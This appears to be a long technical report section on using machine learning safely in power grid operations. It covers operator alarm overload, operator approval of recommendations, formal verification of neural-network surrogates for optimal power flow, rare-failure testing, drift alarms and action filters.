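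### Alarms, short decisions and lost practice

Operators have the least time to check the help they get in an emergency, when they need it most. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki, of the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of an alarm flood. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If each alarm took ten seconds to read, reading them all would occupy nearly three people for the full hour.

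Software that groups or filters alarms could relieve this, but it can introduce a new kind of error by leaving out an alarm. An operator is unlikely to catch this error because, unlike a strange recommendation, it leaves nothing on the screen to question. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues more generally that people who trust a high-scoring AI system will not look for what it leaves out.

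Kroposki's slides also show a design for an alarm assistant that gives the operator yes-or-no questions during an emergency, such as whether to change the output of power plants because the frequency is falling. This is fast, but it makes agreeing very easy when a mistake would do the most harm. Giving operators several options, as TenneT does, is safer, but TenneT's operators are planning up to a day ahead and have time to compare them.

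An operator needs time to check advice, even when it arrives quickly. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that recommends actions in less than three seconds and leaves the decision to the operator. If a line will trip after ten minutes of overload, the operator still has almost all of that time, but may need several minutes to simulate the action and phone the people who will carry it out. Earlier warnings would help more than faster recommendations. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a 2021 competition in which learned controllers had to warn a human operator in advance, taking the operator's workload into account. Most of the alarms came from fixed rules, and the competition's designers saw room for improvement.

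Operators can also lose skill over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work through which operators learn, but leaves them to handle the unusual cases it can't. Kroposki says operators make decisions partly by recognising situations that resemble ones they have handled before. An operator whose software has dealt with routine congestion for five years will have handled fewer such situations. This risk is plausible for grids, but nobody seems to have measured it in control rooms that use machine-learning tools.

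The obvious remedy is practice on simulators, which NERC's training standard already requires many control rooms to use for rehearsing emergencies. Trainers could switch the machine learning tool off in some exercises and have it give wrong advice in others.

### When approval is a real safeguard

An invented example shows why it is hard for operators to judge a tool's recommendations well. Suppose the tool makes 2,000 recommendations a year, of which 20 are dangerous. Operators do as well as the turbine detector in the earlier example, catching 90% of the dangerous recommendations and wrongly rejecting 5% of the sound ones. They therefore reject 18 dangerous recommendations and 99 sound ones. A manager who reviewed the rejections would find that 85% were unnecessary and might press the operators to accept more. If the operators then caught only 30% of the dangerous recommendations, 14 dangerous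 actions a year would go ahead instead of 2.

Whether an operator catches a severe error depends mostly on having something to check the recommendation against. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes operators working out solutions by hand and validating them in a simulation tool. The same simulation can test a learned controller's recommendation, as long as it doesn't contain the same mistake. If both use a network map that shows an open switch as closed, the wrong action will pass the simulation. A phone call to the substation or a reading from a separate sensor would be a better check.

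Operators also need a workable alternative and the authority to choose it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says air-traffic controllers can accept, override or modify a recommendation. A grid operator who has no plan of their own can't really override one. The number of decisions also has to stay manageable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when too many arrive, people approve them without proper review. It recommends saving individual approval for the highest-stakes decisions and monitoring the rest.

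*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on them. Awareness offers little protection if the operator has no time or means to check. A company can measure how well its approval step works by adding known errors to simulator exercises and counting how many errors the operators catch and how many sound recommendations they reject.

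Operators have hours to check the forecast for a day-ahead schedule against other sources, so requiring their approval can be a safeguard. They may have minutes to deal with an overloaded line, and approval then works only if the check is already set up. When a large power plant fails, they may have only seconds. No person can review an action in that time, so engineers have to set limits on the controller's actions before they switch it on.

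## Calculating a neural network's worst error before it is used

Engineers can calculate the largest possible error of some neural networks before using them. They do this through *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that the output stays within stated bounds for every input in a given range. In power systems, researchers have mostly applied it to *surrogate models*, which are fast learned approximations of slow physical calculations.

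### Why operators want surrogate models

The slow calculation is often optimal power flow. Operators would like to run it for thousands of possible combinations of wind, sunshine and demand, and to check each result against the failure of any line. With 1,000 combinations and 400 lines, the 400,000 calculations would take more than four days at one second each. A surrogate 1,000 times as fast would finish in under seven minutes.

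*Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) puts the speed-up from using a neural network surrogate for optimal power flow at 100 to 1,000 times. Another kind of surrogate only labels a state of the grid as safe or unsafe. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) trained one for a 14-bus test grid in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. The conventional check for line failures and loss of stability took 0.22 seconds, and the network took 0.00007 seconds.

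The severe error for such a classifier is to label an unsafe state as safe. Another of their networks, for a 162-bus grid, had an overall accuracy of 90.5% but labeled 609 of 13,944 unsafe test cases as safe.

### Why tests can miss the worst input

A surrogate that passes thousands of tests can still make a much larger error on an input that wasn't tested, because a grid has too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Closing the Loop* that ten inputs with only ten values each make 10 billion combinations.

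Even a small test grid with 39 buses has 21 loads. Suppose the worst error occurs when each load is in a specific tenth of its range, the top for some loads and the bottom for others. A random sample has a one-in-ten chance of matching at each load, so it matches at all 21 about once in $10^{21}$ tries. Usually some loads affect the error much more than others, which improves the odds, but 100,000 samples may still all be far from the worst case.

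### How the calculation works

The method is easiest to follow on a network with a single unit. Suppose demand $d$ lies between 0 and 100 megawatts. A cheap generator supplies the first 60, and an expensive one supplies the rest, so the expensive generator's correct output is $g=\max(0,\,d-60)$. The surrogate has learned $0.9\max(0,\,d-58)$ instead, which is correct at a demand of 78. If the test cases all lay between 60 and 90, testing could find a shortfall of at most 1.2 megawatts.

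The function $\max(0,\,\cdot)$ is a *rectified linear unit*, the kind described earlier that replaces negative sums with zero. A program for linear optimisation can't handle the bend in it directly. Engineers therefore write the unit's output $z$ as four linear constraints with one binary variable $b$, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge d-58,\qquad z\le 42\,b,\qquad z\le (d-58)+58\,(1-b)$$

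The numbers come from the range of $d-58$, which is −58 to 42. If $b$ is 0, the first and third constraints force $z$ to be 0, and the second allows this only when demand is at most 58. If $b$ is 1, the second and fourth force $z$ to equal $d-58$. The constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly.

The correct output $g$ gets the same treatment, with its own binary variable $c$. An optimiser then searches for the demand that makes the shortfall as large as possible:

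$$\max\;\bigl(g-0.9\,z\bigr)\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le d\le 100$$

There are only four combinations of $b$ and $c$ to consider.

| Network's unit | Correct output | Demand | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Zero | 0 to 58 MW | 0 |
| On | Zero | 58 to 60 MW | 0 |
| On | Positive | 60 to 100 MW | 2.2 MW |
| Off | Positive | Impossible | None |

The worst case is a demand of 100, where the correct output is 40 megawatts and the network gives 37.8. No demand in the range can produce a shortfall above 2.2 megawatts.

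A network with 150 units has about $10^{45}$ combinations, too many to list. Optimisers avoid checking most of them by using *branch and bound*. They first let each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but overstates the worst error. In the example, $c=0.58$ at a demand of 58 would allow a "correct" output of 23.2 while the network gives zero, so the first ceiling on the shortfall is 23.2. The optimiser then fixes $c$ at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, and the ceilings drop to 0 and 2.2. A demand of 100 produces a shortfall of 2.2, so the search ends. In a large network, the optimiser can discard a whole branch as soon as its ceiling falls below an error it has already found. If time runs out, the worst error is still guaranteed not to exceed the remaining ceiling, though that ceiling may be far above it.

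The guarantee holds only for the stated range. If demand can reach 150 megawatts, the same network's worst shortfall is 7.2, where it gives 82.8 instead of the correct 90. The engineer also has to recalculate the numbers in the constraints. If the 42 were left unchanged, the constraints would rule out any demand above 100, and the optimiser would wrongly report 2.2 again.

On a full grid, the network takes every load as its input and returns a setting for every generator. To find the worst breach of a generator's limit, the optimiser needs only the network and the limit, because it doesn't have to know the cheapest solution. Lines need some physics as well. Most studies use a simplified model known as DC optimal power flow. Despite its name, it describes an alternating-current grid, but it treats voltages as constant so that the equations become linear. The worst line overload is then

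$$\nu_{\text{line}}=\max_{d\in D}\;\max\Bigl(\bigl|H\,(\hat p(d)-d)\bigr|-F,\;0\Bigr)$$

where $D$ is the stated range of loads, $\hat p(d)$ is the network's generator settings, $H$ converts the power entering and leaving at each bus into line flows, and $F$ is the lines' limits.

### From safety labels to megawatts

Much of this work comes from Spyros Chatzivasileiadis's group at the Technical University of Denmark, which began with classifiers. For a given state of the grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis calculated the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the classifier's label, which proves that any smaller change leaves the label the same.

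For a neural network with three layers of 50 units on a 9-bus grid, each calculation took 5.5 seconds on average. Setting 80% of the network's weights to zero and retraining the rest cut this to 0.3 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%. For a network with four layers of 100 units on a 162-bus grid, the calculation took 22 seconds with this change, but without it there was no answer after 50 minutes.

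Proving which label a network will give does not prove that the label is correct. The simplified 9-bus network provably gives the label "safe" as long as no generator or load rises more than 32.7% of the way from its minimum to its maximum. But the grid itself is safe only up to 31.7%, so some operating points that are guaranteed to be labeled "safe" are unsafe. The proof is useful here because it shows exactly where the network's labels are wrong.

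A year later, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated in megawatts how large the errors could be. They trained networks with three layers of 50 units to solve DC optimal power flow, with each load varying between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table shows how far the networks exceeded generator limits, averaged over five networks.

| Grid | Average test case | Worst of 100,000 samples | Proven worst case |
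|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 0.7 MW | 52 MW | 271 MW |
| 57 buses | 0.2 MW | 4 MW | 24 MW |
| 118 buses | 8 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| 162 buses | 9 MW | 228 MW | 1,563 MW |
| 300 buses | 15 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW |

On the largest grid, the proven worst violation was about 16% of the grid's maximum demand, almost eight times as large as the worst in 100,000 samples. The difference was greater for line overloads on the 118-bus grid, where the worst overload was 16 megawatts in the samples and 511 megawatts in the proof. On the 57-bus grid, however, the networks provably never overload a line within the range.

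The calculations ran on a laptop. On average, working out tight bounds for the units took 3.4 minutes and finding the worst violations took 1.4 minutes. Calculating how far the cost of a network's answer could exceed the minimum was harder, because the optimiser then also has to represent the true cheapest solution. For the 162- and 300-bus grids, this calculation had not finished after three hours.

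These worst cases may be too pessimistic for everyday operation. They lay at the edges of the input range, and each load could vary independently, so one district could be at its maximum while the next was at its minimum. Real loads tend to rise and fall in groups. An engineer can add constraints that exclude impossible combinations, such as generation that doesn't match demand. The 2019 study calculated how far generation on the 162-bus grid had to rise above zero before the classifier could first output "safe". The result was 59.4% of the range without this constraint and 65.2% with it, much closer to the true 66.2%. But if a constraint excludes a combination that is merely rare, the proof will not cover events that produce it, such as a storm.

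Another remedy is to train the network on a wider range of loads than it will face in use. Venzke and colleagues found that on three grids, narrowing the range in use from 60–100% of maximum load to 68–92% reduced every worst-case figure by more than 80%. These reductions hold only while the grid stays inside the narrower range. They also left out loads above 100% because the grid often could not meet them without disconnecting customers, so the proofs don't cover the emergencies in which operators most need a correct answer.

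### Training on the worst inputs

Verification also identifies the input that causes an error, and engineers can use that input to improve the network. In 2019, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis looked for small changes to their 9-bus training cases that made the network mislabel them. They found 1,152 such cases, labelled them correctly and retrained the network. Accuracy on separate test cases rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test cases that the network could mislabel after a change of up to 10% fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

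Stiasny and colleagues turned this into a repeating cycle in 2022. Each round of training is followed by a search, using a verification step and the network, for inputs where more data would help, such as states close to the stability limit. A physical simulation computes the correct answers, and the new cases are added to the training set. The team applied the cycle to a detailed model of a proposed wind power hub in the North Sea. Engineers have to repeat the proof after the final round, because retraining can remove one worst case and create another.

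Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis took a more direct approach the same year and made the worst violation part of the quantity that training minimises:

$$\Lambda_0L_0+\Lambda_{\text{wc}}L_{\text{wc}}$$

Here $L_0$ is the average error on the training data, $L_{\text{wc}}$ is the worst violation over the whole input range, and the two $\Lambda$s set their relative importance. At each step, an optimiser finds the worst input and records which units are on. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce both terms. The table shows the worst violation of generator limits for small networks (three layers of 15 units) trained to solve the full alternating-current (AC) problem.

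| Grid | Ordinary training | Penalty for violations in the training data | Worst case included in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 42 MW | 42 MW | 0 MW |
| 57 buses | 13 MW | 13 MW | 6 MW |
| 118 buses | 8,679 MW | 9,069 MW | 4,659 MW |
| 162 buses | 13,342 MW | 13,141 MW | 10,305 MW |

The networks' average error was never above 1.1%, but even after the new training, the worst violation on the 118-bus grid was larger than the grid's total maximum demand of 4,242 megawatts. An error this large is easy to catch by comparing each generator's setting with its rating. A line overload is harder to notice because it depends on all the generators and loads together. The new training left out line limits to save computing time.

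The middle column shows that penalising violations in the training data barely improved the worst case. An earlier paper from the group, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), had found that such penalties cut the worst generator violation by at least 25%, so the benefit seems to depend on the grid and the training. Including the worst case in training was more reliable, but took one to two hours, compared with three to five minutes for ordinary training.

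### Faster proofs and larger grids

General-purpose optimisers scale poorly to larger networks. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) instead uses α,β-CROWN, a specialised program that runs on graphics processors. The program encloses each unit's bent function between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the layers to get an upper bound on the output. If that upper bound is within the limit, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the program splits the problem into branches, as in the earlier example.

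The program normally checks one property at a time, whereas a grid has hundreds of limits. The researchers solved this with a simple identity:

$$\min(x,y)=x-\max(0,\,x-y)$$

The right-hand side is a rectified linear unit. Adding a few layers of these units to the network made it output the smallest safety margin among all the generators, and the program could check that margin in one run.

The researchers tested this on a network with 1,000 units for the 300-bus grid, with each load varying by up to 25% in either direction. α,β-CROWN completed the hardest proof in 18 seconds, while Gurobi, a leading commercial optimiser, had not finished after an hour. However, that proof succeeded only after the researchers raised the generator limits by 20%. At the real limits, α,β-CROWN found a violation in about six seconds. An engineer could train a new network with stricter limits to leave a margin,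 but that network would need its own proof.

Checking a network's settings against the N−1 criterion for single failures was much harder. The team could demonstrate its method for this check only on a four-bus grid and a four-unit network.

*Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) addresses exact worst-case calculations for large grids. For the simplified DC problem, *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) addresses the harder question of excess cost on grids with up to 1,354 buses, limiting each search to six hours.

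The largest AC example appears to be the 793-bus grid in Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. Their network had three layers of 250 units and predicted the voltage at every bus, from which every line flow and generator output can be calculated. They included fast estimates of the worst case in training, then used α,β-CROWN to calculate upper bounds on the worst case after training. The table shows breaches of the limits by networks trained this way, with generator outputs converted to megawatts on the 100-megawatt base usual for these test grids.

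| Grid | Voltage: worst of 5,000 tests | Voltage: proven ceiling | Generator: worst of 5,000 tests | Generator: proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% of nominal | 13% | 30 MW | 73 MW |
| 118 buses | 2% | 38% | 148 MW | 232 MW |
| 300 buses | 8% | 37% | 370 MW | 1,720 MW |
| 793 buses | 5% | 35% | 76 MW | 466 MW |

The new training greatly lowered the ceilings. With ordinary training, the ceiling for a generator on the 793-bus grid was 382,000 megawatts, about 29 times the whole grid's demand. That figure mostly reflects loose bounds, since the worst error in the tests was 75 megawatts.

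The improved ceilings are still too high to be of much practical use. On the 793-bus grid, the ceiling guarantees only that voltage will not go more than 35% beyond its limits, while operators normally keep voltages within several per cent of nominal. The true worst case on that grid lies somewhere between 5% and 35%. More computing time might narrow this gap, since Giraud and colleagues allowed each search on the two larger grids only 300 seconds. But the time limit does not fully explain the large ceilings, which remained even with the input range shrunk almost to a single point, because the AC equations multiply voltages and currents together and straight-line bounds fit such products poorly.

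The only complete success was a proof that the 57-bus network never overloads a line. The utility grid that Li and colleagues studied is much larger, with roughly 20,000 buses.

### What a proof leaves out

Because the network for the 793-bus grid predicts voltages, the demand implied by its answer doesn't exactly match the demand it was given. The mismatch was only 1.3% for the grid as a whole, but averaged about 15% at individual loads. The proof about line flows is therefore correct, but for a somewhat different pattern of demand from the one the operator has to serve.

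Proofs for the DC problem have a similar weakness. A network that provably never overloads a line in the simplified equations may still overload one on the real grid, where voltages vary. The line data can also be wrong. If a line's recorded impedance is too high, the real line carries more power than calculated. A proof also doesn't cover errors in the input, so if a meter reads 80 megawatts when demand is 100, the network may give an answer that is provably acceptable for 80. Finding these problems requires checking the data and the grid model, because more computing would not reveal them.

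Most proofs also assume a fixed layout of lines, so each of the many switching changes in an ordinary day could invalidate a proof. The operator could verify the likely layouts in advance. Venzke and colleagues needed 1.4 minutes per search on average. At that rate, one search for each possible line failure in the 300-bus grid, which has 411 lines, would take almost ten hours, although computers could run the searches in parallel. Checking every pair of failures would take about 200 times as much work. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) covers models whose outputs are the switching decisions. For these, the proof has to bound how much demand a bad decision could leave unserved.

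Formal verification is also less useful for forecasting. In optimal power flow, the optimiser can compare the network's answer with physical limits or with the true cheapest solution. No equation gives tomorrow's demand, so nobody can prove how wrong a demand forecast might be. Engineers can still prove how the forecast itself behaves. The ceiling on the river-flow networks is a simple example, and an engineer could try to prove that a demand model's forecast never falls as a winter evening gets colder. Such a proof would rule out one kind of bad extrapolation, but it would not show that the forecast is accurate.

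### Repairing each answer instead

A different approach is to correct each of the network's answers before using it. The simplest correction is to clip every generator setting to its limits, but this can upset the balance between supply and demand. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts, generator A can produce at most 60, and the network outputs 70 for A and 30 for B. Clipping A to 60 leaves the grid 10 megawatts short. Raising B to 40 restores the balance, but may overload the line that carries B's power.

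A conventional power-flow calculation can take the neural network's settings and work out the resulting voltages and flows. One generator, the *slack* generator, makes up any difference between supply and demand. The result obeys the physics but may still exceed operating limits. The slack generator plays the same role in Venzke and colleagues' DC tests, where it had the worst generator violation in 18 of 35 cases. Giraud and colleagues also tested neural networks followed by a power-flow calculation, and on three of the four grids the worst test case still overloaded a line.

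A full repair solves a second optimisation problem, such as finding the settings closest to the network's answer that satisfy every limit. If the solver succeeds, the result is feasible under the grid model, even for an input far outside the training data, but it may still be expensive or far from the network's answer. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* tries to calculate how far off a repaired answer can be. The researchers found the exact worst case for grids with 3 and 14 buses, but with 37 buses the gap between their upper and lower bounds was still at least 55%.

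Engineers can also build the repair into the surrogate. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes models whose final layers turn a rough prediction into a feasible solution. The network is trained with these layers in place, so it learns to make predictions that are good after repair.

Feasible settings can still cost more than necessary. For each case, a second, *dual* calculation gives a value that the lowest possible cost can't be below. If the repaired settings cost £1.02 million and the dual value is £1 million, the settings are at most 2% too expensive, even if the true optimum is unknown. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) builds on this principle. The most cautious option is to use the network's answer only as a starting point for a conventional solver. A bad prediction then wastes time, but the solver still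 enforces the limits. The speed-up is usually smaller than when the network's answer is used directly.

How much the lost speed matters depends on the task. On the 793-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 60,000 times for the neural network alone and 140 times when a power-flow calculation followed it. If the full optimisation took 14 seconds, these methods would take about 0.0002 and 0.1 seconds. Either is fast enough for a dispatch program that runs every five minutes, so there is little reason to skip the power-flow calculation, and there may even be time for a full repair.

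With the same difference in speed, the 400,000 cases at the start of this section would take a conventional solver 11 hours and the network about a minute and a half. An operator might therefore let the network screen all the cases and send only those it labels unsafe to the solver. The solver would correct false alarms, but it would never check a dangerous case that the network had labelled safe. A proof would therefore be most valuable for screening, provided it covers the line failures and the range of demand the operator is worried about.

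## Testing for rare failures and guarding against them in operation

Nobody can prove a limit on how wrong a demand forecast might be, so utilities have to judge forecasting models by testing them. But even a long test with no severe errors provides little evidence about rare ones.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model has the same small probability $p$ of a severe error every day, and the days are independent. The chance of no severe error in $n$ days is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

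$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 days without a severe error, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors is 0.3% a day, or about one a year. A utility would need 30 years without a severe error to show, with the same confidence, that the model makes at most one in ten years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long software should go on working if the only thing known about it is that it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The chance that it lasts a further time $t$ is

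$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 days without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 27% chance of failing within a year. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired version needs its own long run without failures. By the same reasoning, a model that staff retrain every week never builds up a long failure-free record.

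Real days are not independent, which makes the evidence weaker still. A cold spell or a broken sensor can spoil a week of forecasts, so seven bad days may be one failure. Hours are even more closely linked. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) calculated that the typical variation in the day's total demand error was 3.4 times as large in New England, and 3.9 times as large in PJM's area, as it would be if hourly errors were independent. This means 24 hours provide about as much evidence as two independent hours.

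Severe errors also cluster in unusual weather. If the 1,000 days include six cold snaps and the model made no severe errors in any of them, the number of trials for cold snaps is only 6, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate per cold snap. If the test period was mild throughout, the test sets no limit on that rate.

### Replaying storms and searching for failures

A utility can learn more from past storms by withholding them from training. Engineers remove one storm and the days around it, retrain the model on the rest, and predict the storm using the weather forecasts available at the time. They repeat this for each storm on record. In the power outage study described earlier, withholding whole events raised the average error by more than a quarter.

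Tests have to use the weather forecasts that were issued at the time. Nikseresht used actual temperatures, which makes demand models easier to compare but leaves out the error that comes from the weather forecast. A utility that tested its model this way should expect larger errors in operation.

Unlike replays, simulations can include a storm worse than any on record. But random simulations can easily miss the worst cases, as the earlier tests of neural networks for optimal power flow showed. Stiasny and colleagues used *directed walks* to collect more cases near the stability limit, where a model is most likely to mistake an unsafe state for a safe one. The program starts from a simulated state of the grid, calculates which small change would bring it closer to the limit, makes that change and repeats.

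Similar searches have found errors that average scores did not reveal, including the mislabelled cases on the 9-bus grid and the upper limit on the river forecasts.

A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often to expect it. Engineers can estimate the failure rate by simulating severe weather more often than it occurs, then correcting for the difference. For example, if every severe condition is 100 times as common in the simulation as in reality, each failure counts as one hundredth of a failure. If the model fails on 20 of 10,000 simulated days, the estimated rate is 0.2 failures per 10,000 days, or one in about 137 years. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator and the assumed frequency of severe weather.

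### Scoring each condition separately

Some test results already contain evidence about rare conditions, but the average hides it. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) compared forecasts of British day-ahead electricity prices for every hour of 2025. Prices can jump when spare generating capacity runs low, and the hours with very high prices often matter most to a battery or power plant operator. Each model gave a range that should have contained the actual price 90% of the time. The share of actual prices that fall inside such a range is its *coverage*.

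| Model | Average error score (£/MWh) | Coverage, all hours | Coverage, negative prices (149 hours) | Coverage, above £200 (52 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on past prices and basic forecasts | 6.52 | 89% | 48% | 6% |
| Decision trees | 5.85 | 92% | 70% | 71% |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 5.59 | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| Combination of all three | 5.14 | 90% | 81% | 65% |

The neural network did slightly better than the decision trees on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 52 hours when the price was above £200, the network's range contained the price only 6 times, compared with 37 for the trees. Agrawal and O'Sullivan think this is because the trees build their ranges from actual past prices, including spikes, while the network learns a smooth curve from data in which spikes are rare. The trees can't forecast a price above the highest one in their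 training data, so their advantage depends on similar spikes having occurred within the past year.

Fifty-two hours is also a small sample, and many of those hours came from the same few episodes in January. Scoring a model only on the hours that turned out to be extreme rewards exaggerated predictions, because a model that always predicted a spike would score very well. A fairer report would also group the hours by what was known beforehand, such as forecast temperature or expected spare capacity.

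*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to a detector that disconnects faulty equipment. The detector's overall score was 0.99999 out of 1. It missed 0.007% of cases once a fault had fully developed, but 2.11% at the onset. Many of the onset misses probably caused only a short delay, since the detector found 95% of the faults it eventually detected within about 2.5 milliseconds. The researchers kept each fault episode entirely in either the training or the test data, so near-copies of the same fault could not raise the score.

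### Shadow operation

Stewart and colleagues recommend first running a new tool in shadow operation, alongside the existing process, for some months. After that, the tool would make recommendations for people to approve, and only later act on its own. Shadow operation tests forecasts much more completely than controllers, because an unused forecast doesn't affect the quantity it predicts. Shadow operation can also expose software faults that a replay might miss.

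If ERCOT had run its new forecasting software in shadow mode over Thanksgiving 2022, twelve days before it went live, staff might have noticed that it was counting the holiday twice.

Shadow operation can be too short to reveal rare failures. A trial from April to September includes no cold snap, and 180 days without a failure cannot rule out a rate of up to six failures a year. Stewart and colleagues suggest, as an example, moving to automation once 99% of recommendations are correct. The tool in the earlier example, which makes 2,000 recommendations a year, could meet that standard and still make all 20 of its dangerous ones. Stewart and colleagues report no measured results from shadow trials, so it is unclear how many severe errors such trials catch.

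### Input checks and unfamiliar conditions

Since no test can rule out rare errors, operators also need safeguards while the model is running. The simplest is an input check, which raises an alarm when a reading is missing, frozen or outside its plausible range. Stewart and colleagues describe "watchdog" programs that also monitor how long the model takes to respond.

Input checks miss errors that look like ordinary data, which is why Liang's improved rules still missed about 15% of the planted faults. A check can also reject a correct reading from a record storm, so it should flag extreme values for human review instead of automatically replacing them with an average.

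A detector of unfamiliar conditions does something different. It accepts that the inputs may be correct and measures how far they are from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $\mu$ is their average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and how closely they move together. Suppose the temperatures in two cities have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $D$ is about 2. If one is two standard deviations above and the other two below, $D$ is about 9, although neither temperature is remarkable by itself. The cause might be a broken sensor, or it might be a cold front that has reached only one of the cities, which is a good reason to distrust the forecast.

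Unfamiliar conditions don't always cause errors, so these detectors can raise false alarms, as some did after ordinary switching in the tests by Li and colleagues. Few other energy studies seem to measure how well such detectors protect a learned model. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors for reinforcement learning in general, using nine kinds of introduced anomaly. It concludes that the choice of detector depends on whether overall ranking, false alarms or speed matters most.

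The detector can also miss cases where the model is badly wrong. If the forecast is 20 °F but the temperature falls to 0 °F, the input still resembles the training data. The same is true when customers install more solar panels, because the weather and calendar inputs look the same as before even though they now lead to different demand.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm monitors the model's errors for signs of such a change. A simple one sounds when the average error over the past week exceeds a limit. But forecast errors tend to persist for days even when nothing has changed, which makes false alarms more common. In simulations with strongly persistent errors, Nikseresht found that an alarm that ignored this persistence went off after 75 days on average, although it was meant to run at least 200 days between false alarms.

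Nikseresht's own alarm first predicts each day's error from earlier ones, then looks for a lasting shift in the part it couldn't predict. It sounds when the data are much more likely with a shift than without one. On PJM's demand data, it sounded on 5 April 2020 and dated the start of the pandemic's effect to 9 March, almost four weeks earlier. It estimated the drop in demand at 3,890 megawatts. In New England, it sounded 11 times in nine years, and eight of those alarms matched documented events such as major storms. The other three could be false alarms or undocumented changes.

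The alarm hardly affected accuracy, because the forecasting method was already adjusting to its recent errors. PJM's average error was 2.13% with the alarm and 2.12% without it. The alarm's main use is to alert staff to a change in demand and show roughly when it happened and how large it was.

A drift alarm is too slow for most storms. Nikseresht's alarm needs at least three days of data after a change. With the threshold set for at least five years between false alarms, it would take 4 to 14 days to detect a shift twice the size of a typical daily surprise, depending on how persistent the errors are. Detecting a smaller shift could take months.

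The same trade-off applies to alarms that use faster data. *Outage Identification from Electricity Market Data* (2026) describes an alarm that looks for power line outages in five-minute market results instead of monitoring a learned model. One setting gave a false alarm about every 250 hours, and the median delay ranged from 1.3 to 7.7 hours across the settings tested.

### Disagreement between models

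An operator can also run two or more models and raise an alarm when their forecasts differ by more than a set amount. This check needs no past examples of failure, but it works only if the models make different mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini explained why separately built programs often fail together. Some inputs are hard for any program, so a failure by one makes a failure by the other more likely. If $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model fails on input $x$, and two separately built models have the same $\theta$, the chance that both fail is

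$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\theta(x)^2\bigr]=p^2+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\theta(x)\bigr)$$

where $p$ is each model's average failure rate. Suppose that 2% of days are hard, and that each model fails on half of the hard days and never on the others. Each then fails on 1% of days. If the failures were unrelated, both models would fail together once in 10,000 days, but here they do so once in 200. When they fail in the same direction, their forecasts may agree closely and no alarm sounds.

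Comparing two models' forecasts works better when the models learn from different information. In Agrawal and O'Sullivan's study, removing gas prices from the inputs raised the neural network's error by 20% and the decision trees' by only 2%. Removing the wind forecasts raised the neural network's error by 19% and the decision trees' by 38%. A large gap between the two models' forecasts would be worth investigating. Agrawal and O'Sullivan combined the forecasts instead of using the gap as an alarm, so their study doesn't show how many false alarms there would be.

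### Action filters

When a learned controller acts on equipment, a filter can check each action first. If the proposed action $a_{\text{prop}}$ would break a limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest action in the safe set $S$:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a\in S}\,\lVert a-a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2$$

If a controller tries to discharge a battery at 80 megawatts when the line can carry only 50 more, the filter sets the discharge to 50, the nearest safe value. Line switching has no nearest safe action, so the filter would try the controller's actions in order of preference until one passed a simulation.

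Stewart and colleagues recommend a rule-based check of this kind but give no miss rates. The closest measured result is from the RL2Grid benchmark described earlier, where simple switching rules brought the survival rate close to 100% on the smallest grid but left it below 30% on the largest. A filter therefore can't make up for a poor controller.

A filter also fails if its safe set is wrong. An out-of-date network map or a faulty meter can make an unsafe action look safe. Sometimes no safe action is left, and the filter needs an instruction for that too, such as calling the operator.

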